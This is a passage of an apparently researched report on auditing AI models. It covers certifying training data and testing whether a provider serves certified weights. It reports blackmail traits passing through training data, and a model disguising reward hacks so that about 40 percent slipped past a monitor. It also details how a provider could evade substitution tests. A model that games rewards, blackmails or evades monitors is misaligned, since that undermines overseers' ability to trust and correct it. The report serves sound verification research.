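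The researchers fine-tuned Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo, an open model family. Both traits appeared when a larger Gemini model had written the answers, but neither did when the researchers used Olmo's own training answers, so the traits came largely from the answers.

They then looked for the answers behind each trait. For the confusion about dates, they picked out 734 prompts whose answers mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to these prompts with Olmo's removed the trait, but deleting the prompts and answers had almost no effect. The same happened for blackmail with 540 role-play prompts. Apparently the remaining Gemini answers still led the model to the wrong behaviour unless it was also trained on examples of the right one.

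Alder could accurately certify that it had removed every example of blackmail from its data, and the model might still blackmail people. The Google researchers do not know which of the remaining examples pass on the traits. They count the two Gemini models' different starting weights as evidence against subliminal learning. Tang and colleagues' results weaken that argument, but the Google researchers also doubted subliminal learning because the students' scores did not simply follow the teachers'.

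### Anthropic's review of its own data

Anthropic once planned to read its training data regularly as part of its safety work. It checked a representative sample of its post-training data and rewards (those used after pretraining) against its constitution, which describes how Claude should behave. In October 2026, an update to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reported that the process had found nothing that existing reviews missed, so the company no longer ran it routinely. A recent repeat on a sample of training data also flagged nothing, and Anthropic retired the goal.

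One reading is that the data had few serious problems left because the other checks worked. In an April 2026 risk assessment of its Mythos Preview model, Anthropic reported that its monitoring of reinforcement learning, when tested, reliably caught datasets known to make models broadly misaligned. It also flagged as severe about 90 percent of the tested reward hacks (ways of getting a high score without doing the task properly). If the regular checks are that good, a further review of a sample should find little.

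The other reading is that the review could not have found the problems that remained. Anthropic's assessment lists kinds of misalignment that post-training data would not reveal. A model may have learned the behaviour in pretraining, which Anthropic believes is the source of blackmail in Claude models. It may draw a bad lesson from many examples that each look harmless. It may also produce harmless-looking data on purpose. Anthropic expected the first two kinds to be less severe.

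Mythos Preview provides some evidence for this second reading. The model behaved in concerning ways during early internal use, and Anthropic said it had not been aware of the level of risk when it first used the model. Anthropic attributed the behaviour mainly to the model generalising badly from its training, and would not have expected to find direct evidence of that in the training data.

Both readings may be partly right, and the published result is not enough to distinguish between them. The roadmap does not give the sample size. Anthropic could learn more by planting known problems in the data and seeing whether the review found them, as it did to test its monitoring.

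The result gives an outside auditor only a weak reason to skip the training data. Anthropic compared the review with other checks that also examine training data, and Marsh would have none of those unless Alder shared them. Anthropic was also looking for its own mistakes, whereas Alder might be hiding something and could practise against a copy of Marsh's monitor. When Mythos Preview could see the monitor's reasoning and had up to 50 attempts to disguise each reward hack, about 40 percent of the hacks fell below the threshold for a severe issue.

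### What the record can certify

A verified training record is good evidence of what went into a model. The model's behaviour depends on what it learned from that material, and nobody can yet work that out from the record alone.

| Property | What a verified record can establish | What needs other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Data included | That training used the declared documents | What the model learned from them |
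| Data excluded | That known forbidden items are absent, as far as the checks and searches reach | Whether the model has the knowledge anyway |
| Computation used | The size of this run | Computation spent on teacher models or abandoned runs |
| Dangerous abilities | Which abilities to test first | Tests on the weights |
| Hidden aims or loyalties | Some obvious attempts to train them in | Tests on the weights, which may miss them |
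| Backdoors | That nobody edited the weights outside the recorded training, if the replay is complete and exact | Any backdoor that came from the declared data |

The amount of computation is the easiest of these to certify. Training a standard language model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. Open-1B, with 1.61 billion parameters and 400 billion tokens, took about 4 × 10²¹ operations, roughly 1/2,600 of the 10²⁵ threshold in Anthropic's proposed law. Marsh could do the same calculation for Alder from the model's size and the verified number of tokens, adding the text the model generated during reinforcement learning.

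It is harder to certify that data was excluded, but Marsh can largely verify compliance with the rule Alder's regulator chose by using the record to check whether the data contains the forbidden sequences. If the regulator had instead required that the model be unable to help anyone build a virus, Marsh would have had to test the weights, because a model might work out the missing steps from permitted textbooks. The hospitals likewise need assurances about the model's behaviour. Marsh can use the record to help choose tests and give the hospitals the results of running them on the certified weights, but cannot promise that the model will behave the same way in untested situations.

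## Testing from outside whether the certified model is being served

Marsh's test results help the hospitals only if Alder serves the weights Marsh tested. Suppose the certificate is sound, but Marsh can only send prompts to Alder's public service, as any customer can. Asking the model its name would prove little, because a substitute model can give the expected reply. Marsh also cannot check a single answer against the one the certified weights would give. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the service normally draws one at random, so the same weights can answer the same prompt in many ways.

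Statistical identity tests therefore compare many answers. Marsh needs a reference copy of the certified weights that Alder cannot swap. Marsh sends the same prompts to the reference copy and to the service, then calculates the probability that a single model would produce two sets of answers that differ at least this much. If that probability is below a limit chosen in advance, such as 1 percent, Marsh concludes that the service differs from the reference. The power of such a test is its probability of detecting a real difference.

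### Measuring the difference between two sets of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, measure the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same character or token. They then calculate

*D* = (average similarity within the reference answers) + (average similarity within the service's answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two sets).

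If the same model wrote both sets, answers resemble each other as much across the sets as within them, and *D* is close to zero. To see how large *D* can get by chance, Marsh can shuffle the answers between the two sets, recalculate *D* and repeat this many times. If the original *D* is larger than 99 percent of the shuffled values, the difference between the sets is significant at the 1 percent level.

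In simulations with 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4 percent against changes such as watermarking the text or storing the weights with fewer bits (quantisation). It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 examples, even when those examples were computer code and the test prompts were passages from Wikipedia. This sensitivity is useful for certification because a certificate covers one exact set of weights. The test was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones.

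In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints (addresses to which customers' software sends its requests), through which nine companies offered four of Meta's Llama models. Meta had published the weights, so the researchers could run their own reference copies. They counted an endpoint as different only if its answers differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit reference copies. Eleven of the 31 did, including every endpoint they tested from Perplexity. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The paper discloses that co-author Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies that passed.

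Quantisation, watermarking, fine-tuning or a badly implemented sampling setting could each explain a difference, so the result does not mean that 11 endpoints were running other models. Only two of the nine companies disclosed any such change. Even a large difference does not prove that another model was running. Perplexity's version of one Llama model was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, but the main difference in the sample answers seemed to be less varied text, which a changed sampling setting could produce.

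A missing space can change a test's result. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, found that Gao and colleagues' test flagged one company's version of the Mistral model every time. The company's software was dropping the space at the start of each answer. After the researchers restored it, the test flagged the model 21 percent of the time.

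Zhu and colleagues' own test sends each prompt to the service only once and to the reference copy 100 times. It then scores each answer by how high the reference model ranked its tokens. If the service runs the same model, its score is equally likely to fall anywhere among the other 100, so over many prompts its positions should spread evenly from lowest to highest. The test readily detected a hidden instruction to ignore safety rules, but it almost never detected 8-bit versions of two of the three models tried.

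An endpoint that passes has therefore shown only that the test found no difference on those prompts at that time.

### When the reference is the developer's own service

Nobody outside the developer has the weights of a closed model, so researchers have used the official service as the reference. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers of models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. They found 17 of these services used in 187 research papers and tested 24 endpoints from three of them. Eleven of the endpoints failed a fingerprint test, which compares a model's answers to chosen questions with those of known models. On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8 percent through Google's own service and about 37 percent through each of the three resellers.

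Zhang, Jiang and colleagues caution that a drop in accuracy does not identify the model being served, and that a fingerprint matching another model is evidence of substitution but not proof of it or of intent. An endpoint that passes may also change later.

This method could detect a reseller passing off a cheaper model as Alder's, but not a substitution by Alder itself, because Alder would supply the reference. To detect that, Marsh needs a reference copy whose hash matches the certificate.

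### Why occasional substitution is hard to detect

Alder could also use the cheaper model for only some requests. In 2025, Cai and co-authors compared several tests for substitution, including benchmarks, classifiers that guess which model wrote a text, and Gao and colleagues' test. Tests that used only the text worked against some forms of evasion but not others. According to Zhu and colleagues, the study showed that a provider could escape detection by serving a quantised model, substituting on random requests or evading benchmarks.

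Log-probabilities gave stronger evidence in Cai and co-authors' comparison. These are the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens in its answer. The tester can compare them directly with the reference model's instead of estimating the probabilities from many samples, but many services return only text.

Random substitution works because it lowers benchmark scores much less than full substitution does. If a provider sent every request to the model behind those resellers, the medical score would fall by 47 points, but if it sent only one request in ten, the score would fall by less than 5, to about 79 percent.

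The number of answers needed grows much faster than the difference shrinks. Suppose Marsh gives each answer a numerical score. The scores have a standard deviation of σ, and the two models' averages differ by *d*. If Alder substitutes the other model on a fraction ε of requests, the average moves by only ε*d*. For a 95 percent chance of detection and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, Marsh needs about

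*n* = (1.645 + 1.645)² σ² / (ε*d*)² ≈ 10.8 σ² / (ε*d*)²

answers, assuming it has enough reference answers to know the certified model's average accurately. If *d* is half of σ, full substitution takes about 43 answers to detect. Substitution on one request in ten takes about 4,300, or a hundred times as many, and on one in a hundred about 430,000.

A test can avoid much of this increase if some of the substitute's answers are ones that the certified model would almost never give. Suppose half of them are. If one request in ten goes to the substitute, each answer has a 5 percent chance of revealing the substitution, and Marsh needs 59 answers for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one that does. If every request went to the substitute, Marsh would need five, so the number rises about twelvefold instead of a hundredfold. But the chance of a false alarm over 59 answers stays below 5 percent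 only if the certified model gives such answers less than about once in 1,100 tries.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) proves that the number of requests needed to detect substitution grows roughly as 1/ε when some answers reveal the substitute, and as 1/ε² when the two models are too similar to produce such answers. Here ε is the share of requests answered by the substitute. The test asks for random digits or coin flips, because each language model is biased in its own way when asked to choose at random. Across pairs of commercial models, it took about 64, 32, 16 and 8 requests to detect substitution rates of 5, 10, 20 and 40 percent.

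Those figures are for ranking a mixed set of answers as more suspicious than an honest one 95 percent of the time. When the researchers fixed the alarm threshold in advance, as an auditor would, the number of requests needed again grew as 1/ε². With that fixed threshold, 80 requests, and a substitution rate of 30 percent, the test had an average power of 85 percent. That average excludes 54 of the 272 model pairs because they were too hard to tell apart. Many of the excluded pairs were closely related models, which are also the ones Alder is most likely to have available.

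The same test distinguished 14 of 15 pairs of companies hosting the same open model. Zhang, Zhang and Qin attribute this to differences in numerical precision and GPU software. An auditor who treated every detectable difference as fraud would therefore accuse many companies that are serving the right model.

### Allowing for settings the auditor does not know

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, October 2026) addresses the problem of distinguishing occasional use of a different model from honest changes to the certified model's settings. An honest company may change the temperature (how randomly the model picks its words), penalise repetition or add a standing instruction, usually without documenting it. These changes tend to shift all of the answers together, whereas occasional substitution adds a few answers that look strange on their own.

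The tester runs each returned answer through the reference model, which gives the probability of every possible token at each position. The surprisal of a token, *s*, is minus the logarithm of its probability, so unlikely tokens have high values. If *H* is the surprisal that the model would expect at that position and *v* is its variance, an answer's score is

*z* = Σ(*s* − *H*) / √Σ*v*,

where the sums run over all its tokens. A high score means that the reference model finds the text more surprising than its own. The test then picks the temperature that brings the sum of all the scores closest to zero, which removes most of the shift common to the whole set, and counts the answers that still score above 3.

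The tester sets the limit for that count by generating answers from the reference model under 16 to 19 legitimate combinations of settings and using the combination that produces the largest number of strange answers. In two of the four test conditions, the limit was five in 200. At that limit, a substitute that answered 20 of the 200 requests would be detected only if at least six of all 200 answers were strange.

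Mei and colleagues checked for false alarms on 26 real endpoints that they classified as honest, which served open Qwen and Gemma models. With 200 requests, the test wrongly flagged each endpoint at most 6.9 percent of the time. To measure how often the test detects substitution, they mixed answers from real substitutes with answers they generated from the genuine model. The table shows the detection rates for these mixtures with ordinary requests, default settings and answers of up to 400 tokens.

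| Claimed model | Substitute | 5% of requests | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Smaller model from the same family | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous release, from an outside host | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous release, from its developer | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Related model from the same family | 95% | 100% | 100% |

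The fourth row is the worrying one for a certificate because Alder might replace the certified weights with its own previous version, or with an update that Marsh has never seen. The substitute's answers might rarely be improbable under the certified model. Doubling the requests to 400 did not make the substitute in that row easier to detect. The same release was much easier to detect when the outside host served it, so detection seems to depend on how a company runs the substitute as well as on its weights.

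Mei and colleagues also ran adapted versions of the tests by Gao and colleagues and by Zhu and colleagues on short answers, with limits loose enough to allow for the same range of settings. Neither detected 10 percent substitution at all with 200 requests. The range of settings allowed for also affects false alarms, which rose from 3.5 to 26.9 percent on the Qwen developer's own endpoint when the researchers left out penalties for repetition and similar habits. One company that openly added its own instruction to every request failed 79 percent of the tests with short answers and 99 percent with long ones. Marsh could avoid some of this uncertainty by requiring Alder to declare its settings when it applies for the certificate, since a narrower range should make the test more sensitive.

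### Marking the reasoning summaries

*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, October 2026) has the auditor prepare the model in advance. Many services show a short summary of the model's reasoning beside the answer. For each certified model, the auditor uses a secret key to choose a different list of words, about 30 percent of the model's vocabulary. The auditor then trains an adapter, a small set of added weights, that makes the model favour those words in its summaries.

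The provider serves the model with the adapter, which it uses through a protected connection that should prevent the provider from copying the adapter or learning the key. To check a summary, the auditor counts the words from the secret list and compares that count with the usual count for genuine summaries of the same length. If the count is too low, the summary probably came from another model.

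The main experiments used four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and half of the summaries came from a substitute. With the false-alarm rate set at about 1 percent, the test caught 99.9 percent of substitute summaries on mathematics, all of them on programming and 97.5 percent on general questions. The test checks each summary separately, so mixing in genuine summaries does not make a substitute one harder to catch. If 20 of 200 summaries on general questions came from a substitute, Marsh should see about 21 failures, compared with about two from an honest service.

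A provider can still defeat the test. Shuffling sentences or deleting words barely affected detection, but rewriting the summaries with a bilingual method cut the average detection rate on mathematics to 79 percent. Zhang, Sun and colleagues also trained substitute models to imitate marked summaries, and in the worst case 63 percent of the imitations passed the test.

The greater weakness is that the test doesn't show which model wrote the answer. Alder could have a cheaper model answer the pharmacist's question and the certified model write the summary. The pharmacist relies on the answer, so Marsh would need other evidence that the same model wrote both. The adapter also changes the weights used to write the summaries, so the certificate would have to list the adapter's hash too.

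### Who can run these tests on a secret model

A hospital could not run any of these tests by itself, because it has no trusted copy of Alder's model. It could save some of the service's answers and compare them with later ones, a use Gao and colleagues suggest for their method. That might reveal a change, but it would not show whether Alder was serving the certified weights to begin with.

| Test | What the tester needs | Who could run it on Alder's model |
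|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Answers from a trusted copy | Marsh, or anyone to whom Marsh gives reference answers |
| Zhang, Zhang and Qin | Answers from a trusted copy and from likely substitutes | The same |
| Zhu and colleagues | A trusted copy that shows how it ranks each token | Marsh, with controlled access to the weights |
| Mei and colleagues | A trusted copy that gives the probability of every token | Marsh, with controlled access to the weights |
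| Comparison of log-probabilities | A trusted copy, and a service that reports its own figures | Marsh, if Alder's service reports them |
| Zhang, Sun and colleagues | Access to the model during setup, a secret key and the provider's continuing help | Marsh, while Alder cooperates |

Alder could put the weights in a sealed environment like the one in Google DeepMind's pilot, so that Marsh would not have to hold them. The environment would confirm that their hash matches the certificate. Marsh would send in the prompts and the service's answers and receive only the test result. Mei and colleagues' method needs two to eight minutes on one GPU to score 200 answers from a model with about 30 billion parameters. A leading model would take more GPU time, but the cost should still be small compared with that of an audit.

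### Services that recognise the test

All of these methods except the marked summaries work only if Alder handles Marsh's prompts the same way as everyone else's. Alder could send any request that looks like part of an audit to the certified weights and use a cheaper model for the rest, much as Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests. Both sets of answers would then come from the certified model, so the test would correctly find no difference, however many prompts Marsh sent.

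Recognising even some of Marsh's requests helps Alder avoid detection. If Alder substitutes on 10 percent of ordinary requests but recognises nine out of ten of Marsh's, Marsh sees a substitution rate of only 1 percent. In the earlier example, a test of averages would then need 430,000 answers instead of 4,300.

Some tests are easy for a provider to recognise. Few customers ask for a random digit 80 times in a row, and Gao and colleagues' method repeats each prompt. Zhu and colleagues avoid both patterns by sending each prompt once and taking their prompts from real ChatGPT conversations. However, they did not try their test against a provider that knew how it worked. Such a provider could use the certified model only for the prompts on which a substitute would stand out. Marsh would also have to disguise its account, payment details and network address.

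The hospitals could help by giving Marsh some of their prompts and Alder's answers. Mei and colleagues' test can score existing answers, so nobody would have to choose which requests to check until Alder had answered them. The prompts may contain patients' details, which is another reason to do the scoring in a sealed environment. Alder could not recognise these requests as a test, because they would be genuine. But it could still use the cheaper model only for questions on which the two models give similar answers.

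Even then, Marsh would have evidence about the answers as a set, not about any particular one. *DiFR* (2025) distinguishes such tests, which check whether outputs fit a model's overall distribution, from checks that use the same random seed as the service. Marsh could get that seed, or a signed report of which weights a machine has loaded, only from inside Alder's serving system.

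## Evidence from inside the serving system

Marsh could learn much more from each answer if Alder disclosed how it was produced. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) defines inference verification as confirming that a specific model, running correctly, produced a given text. If Alder cooperates, there are three ways to do this: Marsh can rerun a sample of the answers, the serving hardware can report which weights it loaded, or Alder can prove mathematically that the certified weights produced the answer.

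### Re-running a sample of the answers

In the first method, Alder logs every prompt, the answer it sent and the random seed its software used to pick the words. At the end of each day, it sends Marsh a single hash of the whole log. Marsh chooses entries at random only after receiving the hash, then runs them through a reference copy of the certified weights, again inside a sealed environment.

Checking an answer takes less time than writing it. A model must write an answer one token at a time, but Marsh already has the whole answer, so the model can process all the tokens at once. Rinberg and colleagues say this is typically 3 to 10 times faster.

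If Marsh re-runs a fraction *p* of the answers and Alder substituted another model for *k* of them, the chance of picking at least one substituted answer is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

When Marsh re-runs one answer in 1,000 and Alder substituted 3,000, this is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95 percent.

The formula does not include the total number of answers, so Alder cannot hide 3,000 substitutions by serving more customers. If it served 3 million answers that day, the substitution rate would be one in 1,000. The outside test of averages in the earlier example would need about 43 million answers to detect that rate. Marsh would re-run about 3,000 answers, using at most 0.1 percent as much computation as the day's service.

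The 95 percent figure assumes that a re-run always exposes a substituted answer and that the log contains every answer. Neither is guaranteed.

### Telling substitution from rounding

Even when the provider is honest, re-running a request can give a different result, because a busy server processes many customers' requests together and the size of the group affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. Some models also send each token to a few specialised parts of the network, called experts, and the choice of experts can depend on the other requests in the group. *DiFR* cites an experiment in which one model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always taking the most likely token, and gave 80 different answers.

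The method in *DiFR* tolerates these differences by using the seed. Many services pick each token by adding a random number to every candidate's score and taking the highest total:

total for token *i* = *ℓᵢ* + *T* × *gᵢ*,

where *ℓᵢ* is the model's score for the token, *T* is the temperature and *gᵢ* is a random number calculated from the seed. Marsh uses the same seed and therefore gets the same random numbers. If its own top token differs from the one Alder sent, Marsh subtracts the total for Alder's token from the total for its own. Rounding can tip a near-tie, which leaves a small gap. Different weights tend to produce larger gaps, or more of them.

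In tests on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly between honest runs. About 300 tokens were enough to recognise a version with 4-bit weights almost perfectly. The method also withstood a trick that defeated a simpler test, which measures only how probable the answer is under the certified model. A dishonest provider can pass that test by adjusting the temperature of a cheaper model until the average probability looks right.

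Alder should not choose the seed, at least for short answers. If the answer is "yes" or "no", Alder could try a few seeds until one made the certified model give the same answer as the substitute. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) avoids this by deriving the seed from a random number that the customer sends.

False alarms are a bigger problem when substitution is rare. Of the 3,000 answers that Marsh re-runs from a day's 3 million, only about three would be substitutes. The detection results in *DiFR* are for tests that wrongly flag up to 1 percent of honest batches. If Marsh judged each answer separately at that rate, it would also flag about 30 honest ones. It would need a stricter limit or a more precise second check on the flagged answers, such as re-running them on the same type of GPU with the same software. With matching equipment, even the smallest changes tested were detectable, given a few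 thousand tokens.

A few thousand tokens is more than most answers contain. Marsh can pool many answers to detect an 8-bit version that Alder serves to everyone, but if Alder uses it for only one request in 1,000, the other answers in the pool will hide the difference. *DiFR* also doesn't test speculative decoding, a common speedup in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one accepts or rejects them. Alder would probably have to log more information before Marsh could re-run such answers.

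### Making inference repeatable

Marsh would not need a tolerance if inference always gave the same bits. Researchers at Thinking Machines Lab showed in 2025 that software can add numbers in the same order regardless of how many requests it is handling. A re-run with the same model, software and type of chip then matches exactly, so a single differing token is evidence of a fault or a substitution. DeepSeek's deterministic software for training and inference follows the same principle.

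Another option is to run the model on whole numbers, which add up to the same total in any order as long as the total fits in the space the chip allows. Solberg converted Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, to whole-number arithmetic and wrote software to serve it. For a single request, the converted model generated text slightly faster than a standard 8-bit version. With 32 requests at once, it ran at 79 percent of the standard version's speed and took 2.7 times as long to read the prompts.

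The conversion also made the model somewhat worse. In a test on Wikipedia text, the converted model's most likely next token matched the original 16-bit model's at 86.3 percent of positions. Marsh would therefore have to test and certify the whole-number version.

### Checking one block of an answer

AFTUNE, the system in *Trusting What You Cannot See* that checks fine-tuning in blocks, can check a model's answers the same way. After the provider commits to the activations, the customer picks one group of layers, and a sealed processor on the provider's side recomputes the activations from that group.

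If a different model produced the activations, every group should fail, so checking one is enough. A provider that alters only one group is harder to catch. Suppose Alder's model has eight groups, Alder alters one of them in each of 3,000 answers, and Marsh checks one random group in one answer out of 1,000. Marsh then has about a 31 percent chance of catching Alder, compared with 95 percent if Alder had altered all eight groups.

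These checks also need a tolerance for the errors that honest recomputation produces. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format widely used for AI, those errors were often as large as the changes an attacker would need to make to steer the answer. With 32-bit numbers, the errors were 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller, and *Trusting What You Cannot See* treats 32-bit precision as the minimum for checking inference. Alder would have to use that precision in the live service, which would take twice as much memory to store the weights as 16 bits.

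Matching activations do not show that the model chose the words. *DiFR* points out that a provider could write any text, run the certified model over it and record the activations. This would save little money, because the provider would still have to run the certified model, but it would let a saboteur decide what the pharmacist reads. Marsh should therefore also check each token against the seed.

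### Servers that identify their weights

A re-run can expose a substitution only after the pharmacist has read the answer. With attested serving, the pharmacist's device checks the server before sending the question.

Phones already check servers' software for some AI features. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, handles requests that need a larger model than the phone can run. Apple publishes the servers' software and records each release in a public log. The phone checks the servers' signed reports against the log and encrypts the request so that only servers running a listed release can read it. WhatsApp's Private Processing, announced in 2025, uses sealed environments for features such as summarising unread messages. The app checks their reports against a log kept by another company.

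Apple and WhatsApp built these systems mainly to keep people's data private, including from the companies themselves. A customer who wants to know which model answered also needs evidence of which weights were loaded. A program's hash provides this only if the program includes the weights or refuses to load any weights file whose hash doesn't match one fixed in the program. Otherwise the operator could change the weights without changing anything in the log.

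Alder could adapt the design by having its serving program hash the weights as it loads them and include the hash in the signed report. The pharmacist's software would send the question only if the program appeared in the log and the weights' hash appeared on Marsh's certificate. The software would encrypt the question, and only a key held inside that sealed environment could decrypt it, so a server running a cheaper model could not read it. Marsh would still have to inspect the program, because a program that passed questions on to another computer could also produce a valid report.

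Sealing may not slow a model much, since it did so by only about 7 percent in the Tinfoil trial. If a model is too large for one machine, each machine would have to identify its share of the weights. Song (2026) adds in *FlashProve-Next* that this approach ties a service to particular GPUs and does not extend to Google's TPU or Amazon's Trainium chips. A developer that serves its model on several kinds of chip might be able to offer attested answers from only some of them.

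### Anthropic's prototype

Developers have their own reasons to check what their servers send out. In 2025 Anthropic disclosed a fault that had stopped its service from choosing the most likely tokens. Some English questions got answers containing Thai or Chinese characters, and the fault went undetected for weeks. Rinberg and colleagues, who include an Anthropic employee, were concerned that an attacker who controls a server could steal the weights by hiding pieces of them in ordinary answers, which would change the choice of tokens. The researchers' re-running method, tested on a 30-billion-parameter model, would slow such a theft more than 200-fold. They would re-run the answers on a separate, isolated server, which can use slower and more secure equipment without delaying customers.

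On 19 October 2026, Anthropic reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* that it had built a prototype of "provable inference", as it had publicly committed to do. The prototype runs on production inference and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. While developing it, Anthropic began signing all of its internal token traffic, and the signing had already caught "one extremely rare, benign integrity glitch". In the update, Anthropic did not give further details of the glitch or explain how the prototype checks the weights.

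A digital signature on a message shows who signed it and that nobody has altered it since. Inside Anthropic, this could expose an intruder who changed a model's output on its way to another system. It would be much less useful to a hospital that suspects the developer, because, as Song observes, a signed receipt is a statement by the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect.

In the same update, Anthropic replaced the term "provable inference" with "inference verification". It explained that its original aim was high assurance in the integrity of its token stream, that several methods could achieve this, and that the old term suggested a narrower approach than necessary. The stated aim concerns the company's own systems, and Anthropic did not present the prototype as a way to convince outsiders. A company checking its own servers can re-run answers because it already has the weights,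 logs and seeds, none of which hospitals have.

### Proving each answer

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces FlashProve, a system that lets a provider commit to a model and then prove to outside users that a response came from that model. It is meant to guard against, among other things, routing services that secretly swap in another model to save money.

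The method resembles the zero-knowledge proofs of training described earlier, but producing an answer takes far less computation than training a model, and recent systems can prove answers from models much larger than any whose training has been proved. In 2024, a system called zkLLM took about 13 minutes to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model, after 16 minutes of preparation. Newer systems handle larger models or longer texts, but they differ in how much of the answer they prove.

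| System | Model | Time to prove | What the proof covers | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens, on one GPU | Every generated token, including the random choices and where the answer stops | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | About 9 s per 1,024-token passage, on one GPU, in batches of 24 | By default, one token after each passage | Yes |
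| Sampled Layerwise Proofs | Llama-2-70B | 21 min for 5 of 163 parts of the calculation, without GPUs | The parts proved | No |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-0.6B | 7.5 min for a sample of the calculation, on one GPU | The sample, within limits for rounding | Designed to, but the security proof is incomplete |

The figures for FlashProve come from Solberg, whose system, Sable, competes with it. Solberg notes that FlashProve does not check random sampling and that it accepts a truncated answer as a complete one. If Alder's service dropped the last sentence of a reply, in which the model warned about a dangerous interaction, the proof would still be valid. FlashProve can also check every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard.

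Sable covers the whole reply, but each proof reveals a little about the weights. After about 19,000 proofs, someone could work out the weights, so Alder could not give these proofs to the public. Each proof for 4,096 tokens is also about 135 megabytes and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core.

Proving every answer would take a great deal of computation. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove a text as the model takes to process it. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives an overhead of 70 to 95 times for FlashProve. If Alder proved one answer in 1,000, chosen after it had committed to the log, these ratios imply that it would need about 4 to 10 percent more computation than processing all the text once. Re-running the same answers would add about 0.1 percent. A zero-knowledge proof takes more computation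 than re-running, but anyone can check it without having the weights.

Sable and FlashProve both prove the output of a whole-number version of the model. That version and the ordinary model would often choose different words, so Alder could not serve the ordinary model and prove the whole-number one. Song's system instead checks the ordinary calculation, allowing for the rounding at each step. But it checks only a sample of the calculation, and under its default settings a provider could get just under half of it wrong in every response and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10 percent would make each proof take about 6.6 times as much work.

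Checking only some parts of an answer's calculation also makes targeted tampering hard to catch. In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) divide the calculation for Llama-2-70B into 163 parts and prove the first, the last, and three chosen at random from the other 161. If one of those 161 is false, the chance of choosing it is 3 in 161, or about 1.9 percent. A provider that used a cheaper model throughout would get many parts wrong and be much easier to catch. To have only one false part, it would have to run the genuine model correctly from that point on, which saves less money but might suit a saboteur.

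Lim and Yong also found that if the sample depended only on the commitment, a cheating provider could keep making new commitments until the sample missed the false part. Each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds on the small GPT-2 model, so the provider could soon succeed. To prevent this, the auditor must supply a fresh random number after the provider has committed, and must accept only one commitment for each request.

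### Answers that never reach the log

Re-running cannot detect substitutions that Alder keeps out of the log. If all 3,000 substituted answers came from a server that Marsh did not know about, Marsh could re-run every entry and find nothing wrong. Alder could also send the pharmacist a substituted answer and log one from the certified model.

The hospitals can catch both tricks by keeping copies of their questions and answers. At the end of each day, a hospital picks some at random and asks Alder to show that they are in the log whose hash Marsh holds. If customers together check a random one in 1,000 of the answers they receive, the earlier formula gives them about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of 3,000 missing or altered entries.

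Alder might reply that the hospital made up the answer, so Alder should sign each answer it sends. A signed answer with no matching log entry then proves that the log is incomplete. This does not protect customers who never check, and if Alder can tell who they are, it can give the cheaper model only to them.

Marsh could also record the traffic itself. *AViD Workshop 2026* mentions a discussion led by Anjay Friedman of RAND on how to log a model's inputs and outputs securely and completely for later re-running. If Marsh controlled a recorder at the point where a data centre connects to the outside world, it could capture requests that Alder's own software left out, but it would miss requests sent to a server in another building.

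To find such a server, Marsh would have to account for Alder's chips, for example by comparing the computation in the log with the capacity of every machine Alder owns or rents. The workshop report describes early research on sensors that measure a chip's power consumption to identify what kind of work it is doing. These readings are noisy and coarse, so they might show that an undeclared machine was busy without showing which model it was running. Mauricio Baker of RAND proposed testing chips' memory instead. If an auditor can confirm that a chip's memory is full of data the auditor chose, the chip has no room for an undeclared model.

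Hospitals that require attested servers do not need a complete list of Alder's machines. Their software would not send a question to a server without a valid report, and a hidden server could not decrypt a question meant for another. A hospital that accepted only answers with a full proof would have similar protection, but the proofs would take much more computation. Neither method would show the hospital which model Alder was giving to everyone else.

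## When the same weights no longer make the same product

Suppose a hospital's software confirms that Alder's server has loaded the certified weights. The pharmacist may still get worse answers than Marsh's tests led the hospital to expect, because answers depend on more than the weights. Alder also chooses the system prompt (standing instructions the model reads before each question), the filters that block some requests, the tools the model can use, how long it reasons, and the rule that decides which server or model gets each request. Alder can change any of these without changing the hash of the weights.

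### The same hash with different behaviour

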